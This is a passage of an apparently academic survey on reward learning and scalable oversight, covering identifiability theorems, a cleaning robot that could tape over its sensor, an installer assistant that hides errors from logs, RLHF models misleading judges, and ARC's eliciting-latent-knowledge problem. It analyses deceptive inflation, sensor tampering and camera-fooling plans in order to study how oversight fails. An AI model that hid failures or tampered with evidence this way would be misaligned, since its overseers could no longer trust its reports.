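Suppose instead that the demonstrations take place in a building that does have tape, and the expert cleans every dirty room without ever touching the tape. The recordings look just like those from the building without tape, but they contain more information. If the expert always takes a best action, covering the sensor cannot be worth more than cleaning. Under the signal goal, covering the sensor would be worth 0.95 and cleaning 0.8, so the recordings rule out that goal.

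Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues describes exactly what such recordings leave open. It assumes an optimal demonstrator who takes every best action at least some of the time. A reward R′ fits the recordings if and only if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is in O(s)

S′ is the next state, and O(s) is a set of actions. In states the demonstrator visits, O(s) must be the set of actions that are best under the true reward. In other states, it can be any non-empty set. Ψ(s) is the value of state s under R′, so the condition requires the demonstrator's choices to be the best ones under R′ in every state the demonstrator visits.

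In states the expert never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make a step leading there attractive. A reward could give 100 points for idling in a room with a taped sensor if it also deducted more than 100 for putting the tape on. A robot with this reward would never tape a sensor, but it would leave a room dirty if it found tape already there. An expert who leaves the tape alone thus rules out one plan for getting a good reading, but not every goal that involves the reading.

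The inference also depends on how much effort tampering takes. If the effort of covering the sensor subtracted 0.3 from the reward, covering it would be worth 0.7 under the signal goal, and an expert with either goal would clean. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would reveal more, because it takes each possible action with some probability. With unlimited data, the learner could recover the value of taping over the sensor from how often the demonstrator did it. With only a few recordings, the learner might never see the tape used.

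### Transfer to changed dynamics

Tape makes something possible that was impossible before. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues also covers changes in the odds of things that were already possible. Let R₁ be the true reward, τ₁ the training dynamics and τ₂ the new dynamics, where τ(s, a) gives the probabilities of the states that can follow action a in state s. Choose any function L(s, a) at all. Then some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁, and satisfies

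E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a), with S′ drawn from τ₂(s, a),

for every s and a where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. A learner whose data cannot detect redistribution may therefore recover a reward that works perfectly in training and has arbitrary expected values in the new environment. Demonstrations are data of this kind, because a policy depends only on the average result of each action. Comparisons of individual runs are not, although they still leave the mask.

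The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action. Imagine a tape dispenser that never works in training and works once in a hundred tries afterwards. Training fixes the reward for a failed try, say at −0.05. To make a try worth 1 on average in the new building, the reward x for a successful one has to satisfy

0.99 × (−0.05) + 0.01x = 1

which gives x = 104.95. Two different probability distributions always produce two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

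The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it allows rewards of any size, as the size of x shows. A tiny change in the dynamics can do great damage only if some rewards are enormous. If the developers know that all rewards lie within a range of width 1, a 1% change in what follows an action can shift its average immediate reward by at most 0.01. This limit helps little in the building with tape, where covering the sensor goes from impossible to certain.

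The theorem also requires rewards to depend on the state an action leads to. If they depend only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and the result no longer holds. The mask remains, because U and V still differ on states that nobody reaches in training.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

These theorems assume that data is unlimited, that people choose exactly as the model describes, and that raters see the whole of each run. Raters who see only part of a run can introduce further ambiguity.

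*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when the assumed model of how the demonstrator chooses is wrong. Some errors are harmless. For example, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect choices is not robust in this way, and none of the standard models is robust to even a slight error in the dynamics or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the damage on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. They prove that no bound below 0.5 holds for all rewards, and at 0.5 two rewards are nearly unrelated. Like the transfer theorem, this result describes the worst case over all rewards.

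An error in the dynamics can be as mundane as a wrong assumption about whether a cleaner knows there is a roll of tape in a drawer. A cleaner who cares only about the sensor's reading, and doesn't know about the tape, will clean the room. If the developers assume that the cleaner did know, they will wrongly conclude that the cleaner cares about the floor, even though their recordings are accurate and their reasoning is valid.

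The discount factor is a problem because behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of about 1/(1 + kt), rather than by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1 in which a person gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, then −16 for exercising, then 30 from the benefits. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks sensible. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. Skalse and Abate prove that observing people who discount this way does not, in general, reveal enough about the reward to identify even the best policy. The ambiguity in demonstrations can therefore cause harm even when the environment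 stays the same.

### Planning for the worst compatible reward

The test for tolerance gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it doesn't distinguish trivial failures from disastrous ones and is hard to check outside simple cases. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. For example, a demonstration by an optimal expert restricts it to rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the *feasible set*.

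They then give each application a loss L(r, x), the cost of decision x if r is the true reward. For planning in a new environment, it is the gap between the best achievable return under r and the return of the chosen policy. Most existing methods pick some reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision whose worst case over the feasible set is least bad:

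min over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x)

The minimum itself measures how uninformative the feedback is for that application.

The rule gives a definite answer for the robot in the building with tape. Suppose the unknown reward for the covered sensor, before subtracting effort, lies between 0, which corresponds to the outcome goal, and 1, which corresponds to the signal goal. Cleaning loses nothing under the outcome goal and 0.15 under the signal goal. Covering the sensor loses 0.85 under the outcome goal and nothing under the signal goal, so cleaning is the safer of the two. But the rule also allows random policies, and the best of these covers the sensor 15% of the time, which lowers the worst-case expected loss from 0.15 to 0.1275. The rule favours this policy because it treats the signal goal as something the developers might want. Developers who know that they want clean floors would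 have to add that as a constraint, because the feedback alone does not contain it.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the approach on a small simulated problem, in which a person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road. They estimated how much more she would like one driving policy than another, where the true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of simulated feedback left any difference from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, chose the midpoint, 0.2, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback would have guaranteed only an error of at most 1.64. Rob-ReL's guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set, so it can fail if the constraints rest on a wrong model of Alice. Rob-ReL only estimates the difference between two given policies, and Lazzati and Metelli leave efficient algorithms for most other applications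 to future work.

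## A software installer judged only by its logs

The theorems on comparisons assume that raters see everything that happens in a run. Lang and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant sets up a computer by typing commands. It installs the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, the software that lets other programs run calculations on the card. The output of each command goes into a log, and a human evaluator picks the better log from each pair.

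The assistant can discard a command's error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to it. If the assistant does this when installing CUDA and the installation fails, the log shows a successful driver installation and nothing about CUDA. The log is the same if the assistant installs the driver and never tries to install CUDA.

Unlike the cleaning robot's developers, who had no examples of a dirty room with a taped sensor, the installer's developers may have thousands of hidden failures in their data. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the evaluator can't tell which runs are hidden failures.

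### The return as it looks to the evaluator

Let s be the full history of a run, O(s) the log it produces, and G(s) its true return. In the example, installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points if the errors are in the log and 5 + r if the assistant hid them, where r is the evaluator's extra penalty for hiding a failure.

| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log shows about CUDA | True return G |
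|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 |
| CUDA fails, errors logged | Errors | −4 |
| CUDA fails, errors hidden | Nothing | −4 − r |
| The assistant stops | Nothing | 1 |

After reading a log o, an evaluator believes that history s happened with probability B(s | o). These probabilities form the *belief matrix* B, which has a row for each log and a column for each history. Each row sums to 1. The row for the quiet log has two non-zero entries, p_hide for the history with a hidden failure and 1 − p_hide for the history in which the assistant stopped.

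Multiplying B by G gives the return that the evaluator expects from each log:

(BG)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all histories s

For the quiet log this comes to p_hide(−4 − r) + (1 − p_hide) = 1 − p_hide(5 + r). The return of a history as it looks to the evaluator is then

G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s))

Two histories with the same log always have the same G_obs, so G_obs is a signal goal, with the log as the signal.

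Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational in choosing between logs, but uses the expected return BG instead of the true return.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training chatbots on human comparisons, treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the histories themselves. It turns the choice probabilities back into differences in return in the usual way, so the return function G̃ that it infers satisfies

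G̃(s₁) − G̃(s₂) = (BG)(O(s₁)) − (BG)(O(s₂)) = G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)

With unlimited data, standard training therefore recovers G_obs up to a constant, if each history always produces the same log and the reward model can give any score to a whole history. The true return G doesn't fit the data. If the evaluator chose according to G, they would usually prefer an assistant that stopped to one that hid a failure. But the evaluator sees two identical logs, so they pick each half the time. As in the case of the taped sensor with automatic scoring, extra examples count against the outcome goal.

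### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average return as it appears to the evaluator. RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs. Suppose that r = 1, that a CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and that the evaluator thinks a quiet log is equally likely to mean that a failure was hidden or that the assistant stopped.

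| After installing the driver, the assistant | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging the errors is best, but hiding them looks best. The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails, so what matters is whether a quiet log looks better than a log full of errors. It does when 1 − p_hide(5 + r) > −4, that is, when

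p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, training favours honest logging only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a quiet log hides a failure. The threshold is lower if the evaluator dislikes hidden failures more, falling to 50% at r = 5. When Lang and colleagues varied r and p_hide in simulations, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" describes such failures in general by defining two errors for each history. The overestimation error is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Averaging these over a policy's runs gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J, so the evaluator underrates it less but it does worse.

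Theorem 4.5 concerns a policy π_obs that is best under J_obs but not under J, and a policy π* that is best under J but not under J_obs. If each state always produces the same observation, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. The proof is short:

1. For every history, E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s), because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over runs gives Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) for any policy π.
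2. Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs.
3. By step 1, Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ is also larger for π_obs. Either its Ē⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its Ē⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

In the table, hiding errors is deceptive inflation. It raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and costs half a point of true return.

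Overjustification appears when the evaluator is suspicious and CUDA is unlikely to install. Suppose the installation succeeds one time in ten and p_hide is 0.9. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, but the quiet log leads the evaluator to estimate −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has an expected return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so RLHF selects it. The assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail and gains only a log that rules out a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

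In this second case, stopping is the best policy whenever CUDA has some chance of installing, but less than one in three. RLHF never selects stopping under those conditions, however suspicious or trusting the evaluator is. An assistant that tries to install CUDA with errors hidden produces either the same log as one that stops or a log that shows a success, so on average it always looks better than one that stops.

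Despite its name, deceptive inflation needs no intention to deceive. It can also involve things outside the policy's control, as when a policy hides that a run started badly. Overjustification, despite its name, can occur without any justifying. In a second example, described below, an assistant skips an installation and the evaluator credits it with a silent success. This meets both definitions, because the evaluator does not underrate an assistant that did nothing.

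The failures also depend on the evaluator's beliefs staying fixed while the assistant changes. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which policy produced the logs. If the assistant always hid errors, such an evaluator would know that a quiet log meant a failure, so p_hide would be 1 and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. A p_hide of 0.5 might have been accurate for the assistants the evaluator had seen before training.

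### What feedback reveals when the beliefs are known

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF uses the wrong model of the evaluator. Suppose instead that the developers know the evaluator's beliefs, B, and use them in training to look for a true return that would explain the evaluator's choices. Theorem 5.2 describes how much they can learn from unlimited comparisons.

It uses two sets of return functions. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each history, by adding up the discounted rewards along the way. Its *image*, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward can produce. The *kernel* of B, written ker B, contains every function G′ with BG′ = 0, which means that G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief about each log. A return function G̃ in im Γ then leads to the same choices as G if and only if

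G̃ = G + G′ + c, for some constant c and some G′ in both ker B and im Γ

To prove it, suppose G̃ and G give the same choice probabilities for every pair of logs.

1. Different gaps in expected return give different probabilities, so the gaps must match: (BG̃)(o₁) − (BG̃)(o₂) = (BG)(o₁) − (BG)(o₂) for all o₁ and o₂.
2. Holding o₂ fixed shows that BG̃ and BG differ by the same constant c on every log.
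3. Each row of B sums to 1, so B maps the constant c to itself. Therefore B(G̃ − G − c) = 0, and G′ = G̃ − G − c is in ker B.
4. G̃ and G come from rewards, and so does a constant return, since the same reward in every state produces one. Their combination G′ is therefore in im Γ.

In the other direction, adding G′ + c to G raises the expected return of every log by c, which changes no comparison.

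In the smallest example, two histories produce the same log, and the evaluator considers them equally likely. The evaluator values the log at 2 whether the histories' true returns are (2, 2) or (5, −1), so every comparison involving the log has the same result in both cases. The difference between the two pairs of returns, (3, −3), is in ker B. It is also in im Γ if each history consists of a single state with its own reward.

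If we add a third option with a return of 3 and a log of its own, the true returns are (2, 2, 3) and the third option is best. The returns (5, −1, 3) fit the same feedback but make the first option best, so an assistant trained on them would earn a true return of 2 instead of 3. Standard RLHF would choose the third option, because G_obs happens to equal G here. A correct model of the evaluator's beliefs can therefore lead to a worse policy than no model at all, if training settles on a return function that fits the feedback but is wrong.

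Unlike potential shaping, the ambiguity in Theorem 5.2 can change the best policy, which is why Lang and colleagues call it "genuine missing information about the intentions of the human". Both histories in the small example can happen every day, so the ambiguity isn't a mask either.

The CUDA task has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. If the evaluator considers these two cases equally likely, feedback determines only the average of their rewards. The true rewards are 10 each, but 20 for a success with errors discarded and 0 for a success with normal logging have the same average, so they fit the feedback just as well. Those rewards would train the assistant to hide errors.

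### A case where the ambiguity vanishes

In the second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. The assistant can also use a verbose setting, which lets the evaluator confirm that NumPy was installed but fills the log with output the evaluator would rather not read.

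Two histories share a log here too, so B alone can't separate them. But the returns are sums of state rewards, and that turns out to be enough. Let D be the difference between the true reward and another reward that fits the feedback, leaving out any constant. Every history has four steps, and the machine stays in the "end" state once the work is over. Wherever a log has only one possible history, D must add up to zero along it:

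1. Stopping at once gives D(start) + 3D(end) = 0.
2. Trying NumPy without Python, which fails, gives D(start) + D(failure) + 2D(end) = 0. Together with step 1, this means D(failure) = D(end).
3. Installing Python and then failing at NumPy gives D(start) + D(Python) + D(failure) + D(end) = 0. Replacing D(failure) with D(end) gives D(start) + D(Python) + 2D(end) = 0, which is the total for stopping after Python.
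4. On the shared log, D must average to zero over stopping and silent success. Stopping contributes zero, so silent success must as well, as long as the evaluator gives it some probability.

The feedback therefore determines the return of every history up to a constant. This argument assumes that the evaluator's values add up state by state. If a NumPy failure annoyed the evaluator more when Python had just installed smoothly, step 3 would no longer hold and the ambiguity could come back.

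Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator and gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact choice probabilities. They set r = 1 throughout and compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the correct B.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a quiet log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the correct B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
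| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stops | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Modelling the beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF did so in none. But only the two NumPy results support the theory, because ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck.

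### Beliefs that nobody can write down

The remedy requires developers to know B, which for a real computer would mean knowing the probability of every possible history given every possible log. Approximate knowledge is sometimes enough. Theorem 5.4 shows that when B leaves no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in B causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. That proportion can be very large if B almost leaves an ambiguity, much as a nearly perfect dust sensor made the robot's weights hard to estimate.

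*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces entire histories with *features*, the few properties that an evaluator cares about, because people don't form beliefs about entire histories. In one of its examples, an evaluator judges code by whether it has a security vulnerability, has syntax errors, is simple and is valid. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, the feedback contains no information about how bad one is, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

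Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the other vulnerability. So the evaluator can miss some flaws, as long as it catches each kind at least sometimes. The developers also have to know which flaws it missed, and if they could find those reliably, they might not need the evaluator for them.

Lang and Forré therefore look for ways to avoid needing an exact model of the evaluator. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest getting such models from the internal representations of a large AI model, with a second version of the AI model standing in for the evaluator's limited understanding. The second version could be an earlier training checkpoint, or the same model instructed to think like a typical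 human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they ran no experiments.

The proposal is simpler when the evaluator lacks only information. Developers would train the reward model on only the logs the evaluator saw, then later let it read full histories. In the CUDA task, the reward model would learn from visible errors that failures are bad, then have to apply this to failures that only the full history reveals. Whether it would do so is an open question that comparisons of logs can't settle.

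*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that hand-written belief models don't carry over to the free-form language AI agents now work in.

The assumption of Boltzmann-rational choice matters less for the failure than for the fix, which needs the exact form of the choice rule to turn choice probabilities back into returns. The failure can occur however the evaluator chooses between logs. Suppose there are three options, and only the worst produces a different log from the other two. The best option carries a small risk of ending in the worst outcome. Standard RLHF has to score the top two outcomes equally because their logs are the same. If it scores them above the worst outcome, it picks the second-best option, which carries no risk. If it scores them below, it picks the worst.

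The theorems also assume a finite world and unlimited comparisons of every pair of logs. These conditions don't hold for a chatbot, so the exact thresholds don't apply, but the basic mechanism requires only two histories that look alike to the evaluator.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern in language models. People were given a limited time, typically three to ten minutes, to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. This resembles deceptive inflation, but these judges were short of time, whereas the installer's evaluator lacks information that more time would not provide.

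Evaluators can also misjudge consequences that haven't happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the one that Lang and colleagues study. A user may read a complete log of what the assistant did, approve of it, and find out a week later that the new driver has broken another program.

Lang and colleagues assume that the assistant affects the log only by changing the state of the machine. This excludes assistants that write their own reports, such as one that manages a client's savings and tells the client that the savings are growing. Yet one remedy they suggest is to let the evaluator ask the assistant what happened, which helps only if training can produce an assistant that answers truthfully.

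## The vault with a camera: reporting the truth or what a human would believe

Asking a system what happened helps only if the system has better information than the person asking and passes it on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how developers could train a system to do this. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but that does not appear in its output, and the problem of eliciting it is called ELK.

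### The predictor and the reporter

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a large number of locks, traps and other devices, too many for people to coordinate by hand. An AI system therefore chooses the actions in three steps:

1. A neural network called the *predictor* takes the latest clip from the camera and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the clip that the camera would record next.
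2. People judge how good the predicted clips look, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted clip looks best.

The judgements depend on the clip, so a plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens can score as high as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but the developers would then be competing with their own system, and Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on winning.

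They would rather use what the predictor has already computed. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because of the photograph, its internal computation must represent the photograph somewhere. So the developers attach a second output, the *reporter*, which reads that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The search program could then reject any plan for which the answer is no.

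Training the reporter requires labeled examples, but people can't label the plans that matter most because they can't follow them. The simplest strategy is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can tell what happened from the clips and the list of actions. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. People answer questions about these easy cases, and the developers train the reporter to match their answers, hoping that it will also answer correctly about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

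### Two ways to compute an answer

What the reporter learns depends on how the predictor works, so the report assumes a simple case. The predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect others. It fixes the variables for the first clip and the actions, calculates probabilities for the rest, and uses them to predict the second clip. The people who label the examples have their own Bayes net, with different variables. They see both clips and the actions, infer what probably happened, and base their answers on that.

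Let z be the predictor's full picture of one situation, and let E(z) be the part that people can see: the two clips and the actions. The *direct translator* answers question q by computing

T(q, z) = answer(q, translate(z))

The function "translate" turns the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". To translate, the reporter finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the person's values covers that point.

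The *human simulator* computes

S(q, z) = answer(q, infer(E(z)))

Here "infer" stands for the reasoning a person would do after watching the clips and reading the actions. The simulator takes only the visible evidence from the predictor. If two situations look the same to a person, so that E(z₁) = E(z₂), the simulator must give the same answer in both.

Christiano and colleagues also give a version precise enough to program, based on the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. When someone asks whether that object is at a certain place, the translator looks for the matching pattern of cells there. The simulator counts the live cells in each block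 and works out which objects a person would infer from those counts.

### Equal loss, and what one error does

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, and that the labellers make no mistakes on the easy cases.

1. The label on each example is the answer a person gave after seeing E(z). An accurate simulator gives the same answer, so its loss is zero.
2. The labellers made no mistakes, so each label is also the truth.
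3. The predictor represents these easy cases correctly, so the translator's answer is the truth too, and its loss is zero.

More examples of the same kind change nothing, as with the robot's 100 rooms.

Suppose that in one example a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake and the labeller writes "the diamond is in the room". The simulator makes the same mistake and still has zero loss, while the translator answers "no" and its loss rises. If the reporters don't otherwise differ, this one example makes the simulator the better fit. The simulator gains this advantage only from mistakes it can reproduce. If a labeller presses the wrong key, nothing in the evidence predicts the error, and the loss rises for both reporters.

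The learning method may have a bias that outweighs a few errors. Let training minimise the average loss plus λ times a penalty R on some property of the reporter, such as its size. If the labellers make k reproducible errors in n examples, training prefers the translator when

k/n < λ(R(S) − R(T))

If the right-hand side is 0.001, a million examples can contain up to 999 such errors. If it is zero or negative, training will not favour the translator even when every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues therefore work on the penalty first and leave errors for an appendix, where they suggest penalising only answers that people are sure are wrong, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking any example with an unusually large effect on the reporter.

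In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove versions of both results. They describe training with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from records of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody has recorded sunshine, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward. Feedback on a question about sunshine can therefore reflect only the evaluator's best guess.

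Under their Theorem 5.1, every "robustly capable" agent simulates the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Robust capability is a strong assumption because it means earning the highest possible expected reward under every change to the environment, and no real network does that. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method with no bias among robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem gives no probability for this, and it does not apply to a method with a reliable bias towards honest answers.

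### From answers to actions

The diamond's location corresponds to the state of the robot's room, and the evidence in E(z) corresponds to the sensor's reading. The direct translator answers from the state and the human simulator answers from the evidence, so they differ in the same way as the outcome goal and the signal goal.

The match isn't exact, because the translator has no access to the vault. It reports the predictor's representation of the vault, so its answer is wrong if that representation is wrong. Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives the value that the agent considers most probable. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Developers can ask a weaker agent only for honesty.

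A reporter can also answer "yes, the diamond is there" without pursuing any goal, such as keeping the diamond there or fooling the camera. The difference between the two reporters affects the vault only through the search program, which uses their answers to choose actions.

Suppose one plan locks the doors and keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time, and people can always tell whether it worked. A second plan lets the thief in but replaces the camera feed with a recording. People believe the diamond is safe 99% of the time, but it survives only 20% of the time. A search program that uses the translator's answers scores the plans at 0.9 and 0.2, so it chooses to lock the doors. If it uses the simulator's answers, it scores them at 0.9 and 0.99, so it chooses to replace the feed.

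The search also makes rare errors common among the plans it selects. If one plan in a million fools people, a test of the simulator on 10,000 random plans will almost certainly find nothing wrong. A search through ten million plans will find about ten such plans and rank them highest, because they look best. High accuracy on typical plans is therefore weak evidence that the reporter is safe to use for choosing plans.

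### Better labels and better labellers

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. The world can be unlikely as long as it is consistent, because they want a method that works whatever the predictor has learned. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but developers can't infer from it how often the method would fail.

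The builder could start by having one person, the operator, tamper with the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the labels. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator uses flaw 9. An observer happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that no one tampered with the vault. The operator's label is "tampered", so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong.

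The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does. It still fails on an attack that nobody could have thought of, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through an undiscovered effect in transistors.

The next idea is to use AI assistants to teach people about such effects. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and teach as well as possible. They object that a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If explaining generally takes more resources than predicting, the predictor will have learned some things that people have not, whatever the budget. The developers could spend more, but a competitor might then deploy the cheaper system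 without a reporter.

A third proposal, imitative generalization, looks for the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the clips. But the best picture for prediction might not contain anything people would recognise as a diamond. The report compares this to aliens handing over the code of the simulation we live in. People could run the code to predict the next clip, but to label an example they would first have to find the diamond in the code.

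Each of these methods improves the labels, but it also improves the human that the simulator imitates, just as the robot's inspector only moved the problem from the sensor to the rug. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules for a contest held in early 2022, the Alignment Research Center wrote that better data probably can't solve the problem. It suspected that the loss has to include a term that depends on the model's structure as well as on its answers.

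### Penalties on the reporter

The most obvious such term is a penalty on complexity. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way to reason with it, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the model's variables to the person's. But the dictionary gets longer as the two pictures become more different. In the Game of Life, it has to list the cells of every object people have a word for, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The rules people use to follow an object grow more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program.

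A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question. Here too, the breaker can make the predictor so large, with perhaps 10¹³ variables, that even looking things up is slow. The simulator's work stays the same as long as the training questions are easy for a person to reason about. To favour the translator, the developers would need questions that are hard to answer from the clips but easy to answer from the predictor's variables. A coded message would not work, since the predictor may not be able to decode it either. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone will find suitable questions.

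The developers could also penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor works out the events before it produces the second clip, which shows them. The penalty would therefore fall more heavily on the simulator, which needs the clip, than on the translator, which needs only the events. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a painted screen that tears an hour later. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the later computation of whether the screen tears.

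The breaker responds with a scenario in which a careful robber first takes over the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the robber controls the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early would do best to say "safe" at that point.

The developers could also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. The simulator needs only the clips and actions, so it should work with any predictor that represents them in the same way, whereas a translator fits one predictor's variables. But a simulator can include a test for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other.

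Finally, the developers could compare answers across situations. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, has a 49% chance of making the camera show the diamond whether or not it is there. The diamond also has a 1% chance of actually surviving, so it looks safe about half the time. People who do not understand the action consider the two explanations equally likely. Over many cases, the simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time, a safe diamond 25% of the time, and hardly ever both, whereas unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, and the two reports coincide about as often as chance predicts.

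This test detects the plain simulator but not one that adjusts its answers to remove the suspicious pattern. The adjustment takes extra computation, since the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe a way to keep that extra computation small by using an intermediate model, though they call their argument "very far from watertight". In their example, the intermediate model is twice the size of the human model but still tiny compared with the predictor.

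### What 197 contestants proposed

The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. A prize required only a method that no known counterexample defeated, not a solution.

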